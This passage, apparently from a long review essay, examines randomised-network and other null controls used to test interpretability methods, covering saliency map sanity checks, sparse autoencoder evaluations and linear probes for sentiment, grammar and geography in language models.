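Σ a(i+k, j+m) · w(k, m), with k and m running from −1 to 1,

where w holds the filter's weights and a is 1 where the ReLU is on and 0 where it is off. In a uniform area, the nine neighbouring ReLUs are all on or all off, so the gradient is the same throughout. At an edge only some of them are on, so the gradient differs and the edge shows up in the map. Adebayo and colleagues say only that a similar principle may "perhaps" hold for deeper networks. The mechanism also applies to the plain gradient, whose maps do change with the weights in deep networks, so it can't by itself explain why Guided Backprop's maps stay the same.

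Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, come closer to supporting the claim. They argue from theory that Guided Backprop partly reconstructs the input image in a way unrelated to the network's decisions. If they are right, its maps resemble edge maps because both depend on the image, and "edge detection" does not quite describe the cause.

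### Whether the result depends on the task

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) objects that the original tasks made the test hard to pass. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a network trained to read digits has to use it, and a random network may well respond to it too. The correct maps for the two networks are then alike, and a method that produces both correctly will fail the test. ImageNet photographs, which usually show one centred object, may have a similar effect.

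So Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which a trained network should rely on different features from those a random network responds to. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digit images and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy. They also placed pairs of small photographs side by side, for instance an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a network to name the item that came from a particular group of five classes, which it did with about 77% accuracy.

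In their examples, Guided Backprop passed in all of these tasks. For the espresso and the baboon, the fine-tuned network's map highlighted only the espresso, while the maps for a random network and for one without the fine-tuning highlighted both pictures. An edge detector would also have marked both, so edge detection alone can't have produced the fine-tuned network's map. It may still have contributed, since the learned weights could select which half of the image to highlight and something like edge detection could produce the detail within it.

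These results also qualify the claim about evidence, because a map can help to exclude one alternative but not another. In the task with digits and shapes, a map that highlights the digit helps to rule out that the network relies on the shape. But on an ordinary digit image, one can't use a Guided Backprop map to tell a network that learned to read digits from one with random weights, which has learned nothing.

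Yona and Greenfeld describe the problem as confounding, in which the task influences both the trained network and the images and so links the choice of network to the map by a second route, through the images. But Adebayo and colleagues gave both networks the same image, which blocks that route in Yona and Greenfeld's own causal graph. The objection is stronger as a warning against generalising, because a method that is insensitive on tasks with a single central object may not be insensitive on others.

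They suggest that some of the original observations "may indeed be artifacts of the tasks". This is itself an artifact explanation, and it rests on new tasks designed for the purpose. The new tasks show that Guided Backprop can respond to learned weights, but not that Inception v3's maps stayed the same because the correct maps for the trained and random networks coincided. Showing that would require knowing what Inception v3 relied on in those photographs. The explanation is most plausible for the digits. There it also covers the test with shuffled labels, because a network that memorises digit images can use only the digits.

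### When the control has an artifact of its own

A random network is an imperfect null model. Adebayo and colleagues point out that its design alone makes it represent images in non-trivial ways, and that such a network can learn to remove noise from a picture given only that picture. A saliency map that highlights the object may therefore describe the random network accurately. The same caution applies when researchers use random networks as controls for sparse autoencoders and probes, which are tools for finding concepts in a network's internal activity.

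Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that randomising from the output backwards creates a further problem. The lower layers keep their learned weights until late in the procedure, and if they don't respond to some part of the image, the layers above can't make the output depend on it. Binder and colleagues randomised the layers of the VGG-16 network above the twelfth. The surface of a lake, the grass and other parts that had been irrelevant before stayed irrelevant, as they should in an accurate map, because the output still didn't depend on them.

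Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay strong. Suppose that every value in one group of inputs to a unit is at least ten times every value in another group of the same size. If the large inputs add a positive amount under random weights, the chance that the small ones add more is at most about 3%, by Binder and colleagues' formula. Some networks, such as ResNet-34, also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. Randomising a single layer near the output of ResNet-34 hardly changed the explanation, and the scores for the 1,000 classes were still clearly correlated with the original scores.

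This objection is serious for comparisons made halfway through the randomisation, but much weaker at the last stage, when no learned weights remain. Adebayo and colleagues found the Guided Backprop maps unchanged even then, so something other than leftover learning must explain the similarity.

The similarity measures introduce another artifact. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

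where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of a patch in the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If a method produces pure noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the SSIM, which counts as an excellent result. Adebayo and colleagues' own calibration illustrates this: two maps of random noise had an SSIM of 0.00023 and a rank correlation of 0.00018. A program that ignored the network and drew fresh noise every time would pass with almost perfect scores. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and for squared error. Since gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, part of the gradient's advantage over Guided Backprop may come from the measure.

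That part may be small. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) reduced the noise by averaging each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. They also scored methods by the relative increase in a map's complexity after full randomisation, and Guided Backprop then did better than the gradient. But in some settings a map of random values ranked above some real methods, so the reversal is not strong evidence for Guided Backprop.

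Binder and colleagues give another reason to doubt the original ranking. They took the 30 regions that each map rated highest, replaced them with patches from a blurred copy of the image, and measured how far the class score fell. It fell substantially more for Guided Backprop's regions than for those chosen by the gradient, gradient × input or Integrated Gradients. An edge detector might also do well on this test, because blurring removes edges, but Binder and colleagues did not include one.

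In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced the pixels that each saliency method rated highest with the average colour, then trained new networks on the altered images. Without retraining, a network may fail on altered images simply because they are unfamiliar. When they replaced 90% of the pixels at random, ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5% without retraining, but only to 63.53% with it. After retraining, the pixels chosen by the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop were no more informative than those chosen by an edge filter, and generally less informative than a random choice. The gradient therefore does badly on this test even though it passes the randomisation test. The tie with the edge filter is not evidence that edge detection produced the maps, because two rankings can be equally uninformative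 for different reasons.

### The test in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the randomisation test, mostly as a minimum requirement. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists the test as a measure of fidelity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls it necessary but not sufficient, and describes the failure of Guided Backprop as the test's most-discussed result. *GeoXplain* (2026) applies it to the weather model Aurora to check that the software works, and warns that passing doesn't establish scientific validity.

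This is close to what Binder and colleagues recommended. They accepted that an explanation should change when the network does, but wanted researchers to use the test only to check whether the explanation changes at all, not to rank the methods that pass. However, every method that Hedström and colleagues tested passes by that standard, including Guided Backprop, because every map changed at least a little. Yona and Greenfeld had worried that the test might be too weak to distinguish between existing methods.

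There is no standard way of randomising a network. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reinitialises ten randomly chosen layers. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) compares three procedures, and its results for layer 4 show that the outcomes can differ widely. The rank correlation with the original map is 0.02 when layers are randomised starting from the top, −0.18 when they are randomised starting from the bottom, and 0.92 when only layer 4 is randomised.

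The choice of similarity measure can matter as much. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises the last three layers of VGG-16 and finds that the maps from one method, SplitLRP, have a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals but an SSIM of only about 0.45 to 0.56. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of a network for medical images, one kind of map keeps a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full randomisation, but the overlap between the top 10% of locations in the two maps is 0.109, when chance would give 0.10. The high cosine means little for maps without negative values, because two unrelated maps whose values average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, also have a cosine of about 0.96.

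*Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. It tests LIME and KernelSHAP, two methods that switch patches of the image on and off. The output of its fully randomised ResNet-50 no longer depended on the patches, so both methods gave flat maps. A flat map is correct for a network that ignores the image, but the study sets its similarity to zero by convention instead of measuring it.

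*GNN-VIEW* (2026) uses a better control in its study of a weather-forecasting network. It makes Integrated Gradients maps for the trained network and five random versions, then compares the random networks' maps with one another and with the trained network's. The similarity among the random networks' maps provides a baseline for how alike maps are without learning. The trained network's maps were always less similar to the random ones than the random ones were to each other, so training had changed the maps. This doesn't show that they had become accurate, which Yona and Greenfeld could check only because they had built their tasks to have a known answer.

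## Sparse autoencoder features found in random transformers

Researchers have also used random networks as controls for a newer tool, the sparse autoencoder, which is used to look for concepts in the internal activity of language models. The original observation is that sparse autoencoders find recognisable concepts in trained models, such as Arabic script or legal terms. In 2025, critics reported recognisable concepts in transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. Adebayo and colleagues had made the same comparison between trained and random networks for saliency maps. The result is harder to interpret for sparse autoencoders, because a random network's internal activity still contains a good deal of information about the text it processes.

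### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each layer, a transformer represents a token by a long list of numbers, its activations. A single number in the list seldom has one clear meaning. In the small language model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied in *Towards Monosemanticity*, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A possible reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, meaning its own pattern across the whole list. This can work if only a few features are present at a time. The list x is then approximately

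x ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ,

where each f is the direction of a feature and each a is its strength, which is nearly always zero.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. Its middle layer is very wide, unlike the narrow one in Schaeffer and colleagues' autoencoders, but most of it has to stay at zero. An encoder turns x into a list of strengths z, and a decoder rebuilds x from z:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

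The function σ sets most entries of z to zero, and training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to bring x̂ close to x. Some designs penalise large values of z, while a TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest entries. Each entry of z is called a latent, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. A latent is only a candidate for a feature of the network. The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance, which is 1 if x̂ equals x and 0 if x̂ is no better than always guessing the average.

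Sparse autoencoders are trained without concept labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each latent responds to. Because there are tens of thousands of latents, they use a language model to do this, a procedure called automated interpretability. The language model reads the passages on which a latent is most active and writes a short description. The description is then tested by having the language model use it to make predictions about other passages. In one version of the test, called fuzzing, some tokens in a passage are marked, and the language model judges whether the latent is active on those tokens. The score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen correctly marked example above a randomly chosen incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

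A high score means that someone can describe what a latent responds to. The procedure doesn't test whether the network learned to represent that thing or uses it.

### High scores without any learning

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on open language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained network with three random versions and a noise control. The versions differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the network's input.

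| Network | Weights | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Step 0 | Random values from which training started | Random, but always the same for a given token |
| Re-randomised with embeddings | New random values with the mean and variance of each learned matrix | Random, but always the same for a given token |
| Re-randomised without embeddings | New random values, as above | Learned |
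| Noise control | Learned | New random values every time a token occurs |

Heap and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to describe and score 100 latents from each autoencoder. In many settings the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while scores for the noise control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the small models. The random networks were also closer to the trained one than to the noise control on reconstruction measures. Heap and colleagues got similar results when they repeated part of the experiment with autoencoders trained on ten times as much text.

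The noise control makes this more informative than a comparison of trained and random networks alone. The control network has all the learned weights, but a word never enters it in the same form twice, and its scores collapse. Scores stay high in the random networks, which have no learned weights (or only the embeddings) but receive each word in a consistent form. The scores therefore depend mostly on a consistent link between a word and its input, rather than on what the network learned to do with it. However, feeding noise to a trained network puts it in a state that did not occur in training, so its activity may be abnormal in other ways too.

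The score also varies little with autoencoder size within a single trained network. For the 1-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues trained very small autoencoders, with 2 latents per activation instead of 64 and 4 active at once instead of 32. Reconstruction was clearly worse, but the interpretability scores were similar. However, autoencoders trained on only a million tokens scored much lower in the later layers.

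The first version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the version published in 2026 is titled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The old title invites the conclusion that the autoencoders' output is meaningless, since a random transformer has no learned concepts to interpret. The new title makes a claim only about the metrics. The first version also suggested that autoencoders "provide limited insights" into what a model has learned, while the later one denies that autoencoders trained on real models fail to find meaningful features. The experiments support the later wording, because two networks can get the same score for different reasons.

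### What told the networks apart

Heap and colleagues' examples suggest those reasons. In layer 20 of a random network, one latent was most active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" (a company name) and "Tony Stark", which share only the token. In layer 8 of the trained network, a latent responded to "Development" and "Authority" in phrases about economic development, which are different tokens with related meanings. These are a few examples out of very many, so they looked for a way to measure the difference.

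They used the entropy of each latent's activity over tokens. If p(t) is the share of a latent's total activity that falls on token t in the passages where it is most active, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(t) log p(t).

With base-2 logarithms, a latent that responds only to "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from the early to the later layers in the trained networks but stayed low in the random networks.

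High entropy matters mainly in combination with a high interpretability score, since the noise control had high entropy throughout and its latents made no sense. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the random networks' latents tended to score worse the more tokens they responded to, but the trained network had some latents that responded to many tokens and still matched their descriptions. An average over 100 latents hides these, because latents that respond to a single token are about the easiest to describe, so they also score well.

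Entropy can also miss learned features. Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred features in one autoencoder that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, such as mathematics or physics. By entropy, these would look as simple as "Stark", although the network has to use the surrounding text to tell the contexts apart. The true difference between trained and random networks may therefore be larger than the entropies suggest.

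Bricken and colleagues had already tried a random control in 2023, on a one-layer transformer. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix. The autoencoder then found many latents for single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of code or LaTeX (a typesetting language), and they could not find interpretations that made much sense. They concluded that training creates a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone. They made this judgement knowing which network was which, but it agrees with the entropy result.

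Board games allow a more exact check, because we know in advance what a good player has to keep track of. Karvonen and colleagues (2024), whose work Heap and colleagues cite, trained autoencoders on networks that had learned from records of chess games and tested whether the latents matched facts such as "there is a knight on F3". The autoencoders did better on the trained network than on a random one. A latent for single tokens is of little help on this test, because the text shows a move such as "Nf3" but doesn't show whether the knight is still there ten moves later. The trained and random networks differ when the test requires something that a network has to compute.

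### Features that are real but not learned

Why should a random network have interpretable latents at all? Heap and colleagues suggest that the text may already have a sparse structure, which random weights leave largely intact. Language contains a great many words and topics, and only a few occur in any one sentence. Suppose that the input to a layer is

x = Dz + noise,

where z is a sparse list of features and D contains their directions. If a random matrix W multiplies x, the result is

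Wx = (WD)z + W(noise).

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the features z are the same and just as sparse, so an autoencoder applied to Wx can in principle recover them. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, but in a small example with three features in two dimensions, the structure was still visible after the data passed through a random network with such a step.

If this is what happens, "artifact" is the wrong word for the latent that responds to "Stark", because the autoencoder has found a direction for "Stark" that really is in the random network's activity. It would still be a mistake to conclude that training put the direction there. Similarly, a thermometer in an unheated house will correctly show a rise on a hot day, but the rise is no evidence that the heating works.

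So whether the random control undermines a claim depends on the claim, as one would expect from Craver and Dan-Cohen's account. It doesn't undermine the claim that a network's activity carries information about certain words, if that is all someone claims. But showing that a latent reveals what a network learned takes more than a good description of the latent.

Heap and colleagues consider a second possibility, that random networks create or strengthen sparse structure. They generated data from 512 known features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and compared it with Gaussian noise of the same mean and spread. Autoencoders could represent the structured data with far fewer active latents than the noise. After both passed through a random two-layer network, the difference was much smaller, and even the noise became fairly easy to represent sparsely. GloVe word vectors,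 an older way to represent words as numbers, also became easier to represent after passing through a random network.

Sparse structure that a random network makes from pure noise is much closer to an artifact, at least for someone who takes sparsity as a sign that concepts are present. But it can't easily explain the interpretability scores on its own, because a latent scores high only if its activity follows something recognisable in the text. Structure made from noise would have nothing to follow, as the noise control suggests. Structure preserved from the input probably explains more of the scores, while structure created by the network probably explains more of the good reconstructions. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect is stronger.

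Bricken and colleagues considered the same problem and pointed to evidence that structure in the text could not supply. An autoencoder is trained only on a layer's activations, not on what the rest of the network does with them, so any sensible effect of a latent on the output has to come from the network. When they switched individual latents off or fixed them at a high value, the predicted text changed in line with the interpretation. A language model given only a latent's description could also identify which tokens the latent made more likely, with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 58% for single neurons and 50% for guessing. A random transformer doesn't offer comparable evidence, because its output is nearly meaningless with or without such interventions.

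### Randomising the autoencoder instead

A different null model puts even this kind of evidence to the test. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model as it was and randomised part of the autoencoder. They did this in three ways:

- *Frozen decoder*: the latents' directions are random and never change, while the encoder learns as usual.
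- *Soft-frozen decoder*: the directions start at random and may move, but the cosine similarity with their starting values has to stay at 0.8 or above.
- *Frozen encoder*: the patterns that activate each latent are random, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, and autoencoders with 73,728 latents. The three tests were automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing picks the latent that best separates examples of a concept from other texts, then measures how well a simple classifier does with that latent alone. In causal editing, researchers take a sentence about Paris, replace some latents with their values for Tokyo, and check whether the model's output now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

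According to the abstract, the random baselines matched fully trained autoencoders on all three tests. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, while the trained autoencoders scored 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72. But the three baseline scores don't all come from the same baseline. The detailed results for BatchTopK, a design that chooses the largest latents across a batch of tokens, are below.

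| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No baseline matches the fully trained autoencoder on every measure. The frozen decoder comes close in probing but does badly in editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the opposite. The frozen encoder is behind on both, and only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons on each measure, across two autoencoder designs and three layers of two language models. The fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. With only three training runs per version, the remaining comparisons don't show that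 the two are equal.

Some of the ties in editing carry almost no information. The score averages whether the targeted fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. In layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama 3, every version scored between 0.48 and 0.54, including the fully trained ones. One frozen autoencoder in Llama 3 had an explained variance of zero and was at chance in probing, yet it scored 0.485 in editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained one. The test seems to have failed in those layers for good and bad autoencoders alike. In layer 12 of Gemma, however, the trained version scored 0.72 and the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73, which is a real match and needs an explanation.

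Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen decoder cannot have found the model's features. By their calculation, the chance that a given feature lies within reach of any of the 73,728 random directions is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. But a latent can be useful without matching a feature's direction exactly. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can also have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to a feature selected in training, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. Since the constraint leaves room for a lot of learning and does not apply to the encoder at all, the soft-frozen decoder is a doubtful null model.

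Korznikov and colleagues also ran a cleaner test with a tighter limit. When they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637. Most of the performance remained, but by the same geometry a similarity of about 0.31 to a feature was still possible.

The editing test also trains a mask on examples to learn which latents to replace. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, it may find a combination that works even if no single latent represents a country. Korznikov and colleagues make a similar point about probing, where some latent in a very large set is likely to match a concept by chance. Passing either test is therefore poor evidence that individual latents correspond to individual features, which people who label and adjust single latents must assume.

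The two kinds of null model test different claims. A random transformer with a fully trained autoencoder can show that a score doesn't depend on what the transformer learned, but not whether the autoencoder has found the structure that is there. A frozen autoencoder on a trained transformer can show that a score doesn't depend on the autoencoder having learned the right directions. Its latents still respond to learned activity, however, so a good score isn't evidence against features in the transformer.

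### Known features that the autoencoder missed

Korznikov and colleagues' experiment on synthetic data is more direct because they chose the features themselves. They generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 feature directions, with about 20 features active at a time, and gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When some features were much more common than others, as seems to be the case in real models, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance.

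The recovered features were almost all among the most common, and under the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% account for about 60% of all feature activations. This largely explains how reconstruction can be good while most features are missing, but someone looking for a rare feature would still be unlikely to find it.

The fourth design was TopK, which Heap and colleagues used. It recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common, and 43% when they were not. The data therefore contained enough information to find many of the features that the other designs missed. Korznikov and colleagues call TopK's success an artifact of the simplified data, because on real activations its frozen versions were again competitive with the trained one. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the competitive scores come from tests that, by their own argument, can't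 distinguish real features from random directions. The scores therefore don't show whether TopK found real features in Gemma. TopK also did best of the four on a second synthetic benchmark, which had more realistic correlations between features.

The published discussion since then has been mostly about the tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the measures in SAEBench, the standard collection from which Korznikov and colleagues took their probing and editing tests. Chanin checked how much scores vary across repeated measurements of the same autoencoder, whether they agree with known features in synthetic data, and whether they improve as an autoencoder trains. Two measures failed badly enough that Chanin advises against using them, though Korznikov and colleagues relied on neither. The others were noisier and less discriminating than researchers had assumed.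 The audit was not a reply to Korznikov and colleagues, but it affects how to interpret their ties, because a test that barely separates good autoencoders from bad ones will often produce a tie even if the autoencoder has learned a great deal from training.

Automated interpretability also mixes up how interpretable a latent is with how well the language model described it, as Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*. The latent for "Stark" is very simple, but the language model described it as being about people or entities with authority over something. If such a latent scored low, the fault would lie with the description.

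### Losing the evidence and refuting the claim

Suppose someone gives even odds to the claim that an autoencoder's latents reflect what a model learned. They expect a high interpretability score with probability 0.95 if the claim is true and, before seeing any random control, 0.20 if it is false. A high score then raises their confidence to about 0.83. Heap and colleagues' result suggests that 0.20 was much too low. If the right figure is 0.90, the same score raises their confidence to only about 0.51, so the random control removes nearly all the support the score had provided. These numbers are invented, but starting from even odds, a high score would push confidence below one half only if high scores were more likely when the claim is false.

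Refuting the claim would require a measure that can detect learned features but detects none in a trained model. Heap and colleagues' experiment removes one argument for the claim, but their further analysis supplies another. They used token entropy, which can detect learned features, and found a difference in favour of the trained networks. The chess result supports the same conclusion.

Some of Korznikov and colleagues' evidence does more than remove an argument for autoencoders. The features missed in the synthetic data count against the claim that autoencoders of those three designs reliably recover a model's features, provided that real features are distributed roughly as they assumed. The frozen baselines count against it less strongly. The February 2026 version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that autoencoders "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms".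 The current version says that strong reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has recovered meaningful features, and calls the findings a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". A verdict would need tests like the one in chess, where researchers know what a trained model has to represent and can measure how much of it the latents miss.

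## Probes that find sentiment, grammar and geography in random networks

Some researchers call a finding a "dead salmon" if the same method also produces it in a network with random weights. The name comes from a conference poster by Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person must have been feeling. They then tested each voxel, a small block of the scanned volume, for a difference in signal between the photograph periods and the rest periods. With a threshold of p < 0.001, 16 of the 8,064 voxels were significant, including a cluster in the brain cavity.

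That threshold lets through about one voxel in a thousand by chance, so one would expect about eight false positives. Finding sixteen is not very surprising, because the standard processing blurs neighbouring voxels together, which makes false positives come in clumps. Correcting for multiple comparisons means making the threshold stricter to allow for the number of tests. Bennett and colleagues tried two corrections, one that limits the probability of any false positive and one that limits the expected share of false positives among the detections. Neither left any significant voxels, even when they relaxed the limit from the usual 5% to 25%.

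In the later journal article of the same name, Bennett and colleagues counted the published studies that had made such a correction. In the 2008 volumes of *NeuroImage*, 193 of 260 had, and the share in four other journals was between 60% and 75%. A sizeable minority of studies had therefore used a kind of analysis that can find brain activity in a dead fish. Bennett told Live Science, in *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, that the poster was meant to encourage researchers who didn't make the correction to start doing so.

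Bennett and colleagues wrote only that an unknown number of the uncorrected results might be false positives. The scan did not show that noise had produced any particular published result, and it had no bearing on studies that had corrected for multiple comparisons. Anyone with the original data could apply the correction, which is an easy way to help rule out noise as the explanation. A result that disappears may still be real, because a stricter threshold also removes some real effects.

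### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a small statistical model that researchers train to predict a label from a network's internal activations. To look for grammar, they run sentences through a language model, record the activations for each word, and train the probe to predict the tags, such as noun or verb, that people have given those words. If the probe then tags new sentences correctly, the activations must carry some information about parts of speech. But the probe's accuracy also depends partly on how much the probe itself can learn from the tags.

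Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, estimated how much probes can learn on their own by giving them a meaningless task. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which it kept wherever it occurred. There is no rule to find, so a probe has to memorise the tag for each word. On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real part-of-speech tags right and 71.2% of the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. It was 26 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the probe with a hidden layer, so the second probe's success with the real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo.

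A probe can memorise words only if the activations let it tell words apart, so its score on the random tags also depends on the network. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes this objection. Its own probing method got 74.48% of random tags right. By that measure it was the least selective of the methods compared, but the paper's other results suggested the opposite.

### One hundred random networks

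Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper they have since revised, randomise the network and leave the labels alone. They train one probe on the real network and one on each of B random versions, then calculate

p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1).

The added 1 counts the real network as one of the networks compared. If it were just another random network, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all B + 1. Méloux and colleagues used B = 100, so the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.0099. A result is significant at the 5% level only if no more than four of the hundred random networks do at least as well as the real one, since four give a p of 0.0495 and five give 0.059.

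They first looked for sentiment in BERT, an older Google language model. For each layer, they averaged the activations over each of 1,000 texts from film reviews and trained a linear probe to tell positive from negative. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer, but none did statistically distinguishably better or worse than probes on the random networks. This is probably because individual words such as "awful" and "wonderful" reveal a lot about a review's sentiment. A random network still represents each word consistently, as it did in Heap and colleagues' autoencoder experiments, so a probe can detect which words a review contains.

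BERT's training may still have added something. The trained model's advantage over the random networks grew towards the later layers, and a larger set of reviews might have made it significant.

The second test used part-of-speech tags for 500 sentences. Probes on BERT were most accurate in the middle layers, and they beat the random networks only there. Méloux and colleagues warn that this does not mean the other layers contain no grammar. Much of the information is already available in the embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. For example, "the" is a determiner in any sentence, so a probe that can recognise the word needs nothing else to tag it. The comparison with random networks measures how much the trained model adds, and a layer can contain a great deal of information even if that addition is small.

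Even when the null model randomises all the weights, a random network can still pass a test at the 5% level up to one time in twenty, and testing each of BERT's 12 layers gives it several chances. Méloux and colleagues therefore also overstate their case when they write that no dead salmons can remain under such a null model. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest remedy, divides the threshold by the number of tests. It would require p to be below about 0.0042, which is impossible with 100 random networks and would take at least 239. This correction is probably too strict, since neighbouring layers resemble one another, but some correction would make the grammar result safer because that result depends on picking out certain layers.

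The comparison with the salmon is also looser than the paper's title suggests. The salmon scan contained no signal, and correcting the threshold for multiple comparisons removed the finding. The probes on random networks, like the autoencoder latent for "Stark", picked up information that was present in the networks, so no such correction would remove those findings.

### Part of a map

Méloux and colleagues took their third test from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023), which recorded the activations of Meta's Llama 2 models on the last token of the names of 39,585 places around the world, including cities, buildings and lakes. Linear probes then predicted latitude and longitude from these activations with an R² of 0.88 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.91 for the 70-billion one, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means no better than always guessing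 the average. Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons that responded to location, and concluded that the models have the basic ingredients of a world model, meaning a coherent internal picture of what the text is about.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the first of these experiments on pythia-160m, the smallest model in Gurnee and Tegmark's study. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of a name. Their null model kept the learned embeddings but randomised the transformer blocks that process them.

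| Where the probe reads | Result for place coordinates |
|---|---|
| Embeddings, before any block | R² of about 0.45 |
| Last layer, random blocks | R² of about 0.38 |
| Last layer, trained blocks | About 25 standard deviations above the random blocks |

So the null model reproduces only part of the original observation. The trained model's lead of 25 standard deviations is not chance, but its size in R² depends on how much the random networks vary. If their R² values have a standard deviation of 0.002, the lead is 0.05, and if the standard deviation is 0.01, the lead is 0.25.

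Méloux and colleagues conclude that the model learns to encode space beyond the geometry in its embeddings. Testing this requires comparing the trained model with the embeddings themselves. Beating the random blocks is not enough, because they lose some of what the embeddings contain. A trained model that merely kept that information intact would score 0.45, well above the random blocks' 0.38. A lead of 25 standard deviations over the random blocks exceeds 0.45 only if the standard deviation is more than 0.0028.

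*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) makes that comparison for larger models on the same places. In Llama-2-7B, a linear probe on the average of a name's token embeddings reaches an R² of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, while a probe on the best layer reaches 0.88 for both. The model's layers therefore make more geographic information available to a linear probe than its embeddings do.

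Barenholtz also used static word vectors, such as GloVe, as a null model from outside the network. These vectors give each word one fixed list of numbers, based on which words it tends to occur with, and do not process context. Probes on them still reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for the places. Static vectors for whole Wikipedia entities, which distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, reached 0.79. That matches the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and is 0.11 below Llama-2-7B on the places the vectors cover.

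Most of Llama's advantage over the word vectors comes from putting places in the right country. Guessing the average position of places in the right country would give an R² of about 0.96. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was only 0.35 for Llama and 0.06 for GloVe. Gurnee and Tegmark had foreseen that if a model has a separate marker for each country, a probe could learn where the countries are from its own training data. Those locations would then be stored in the probe rather than in the model.

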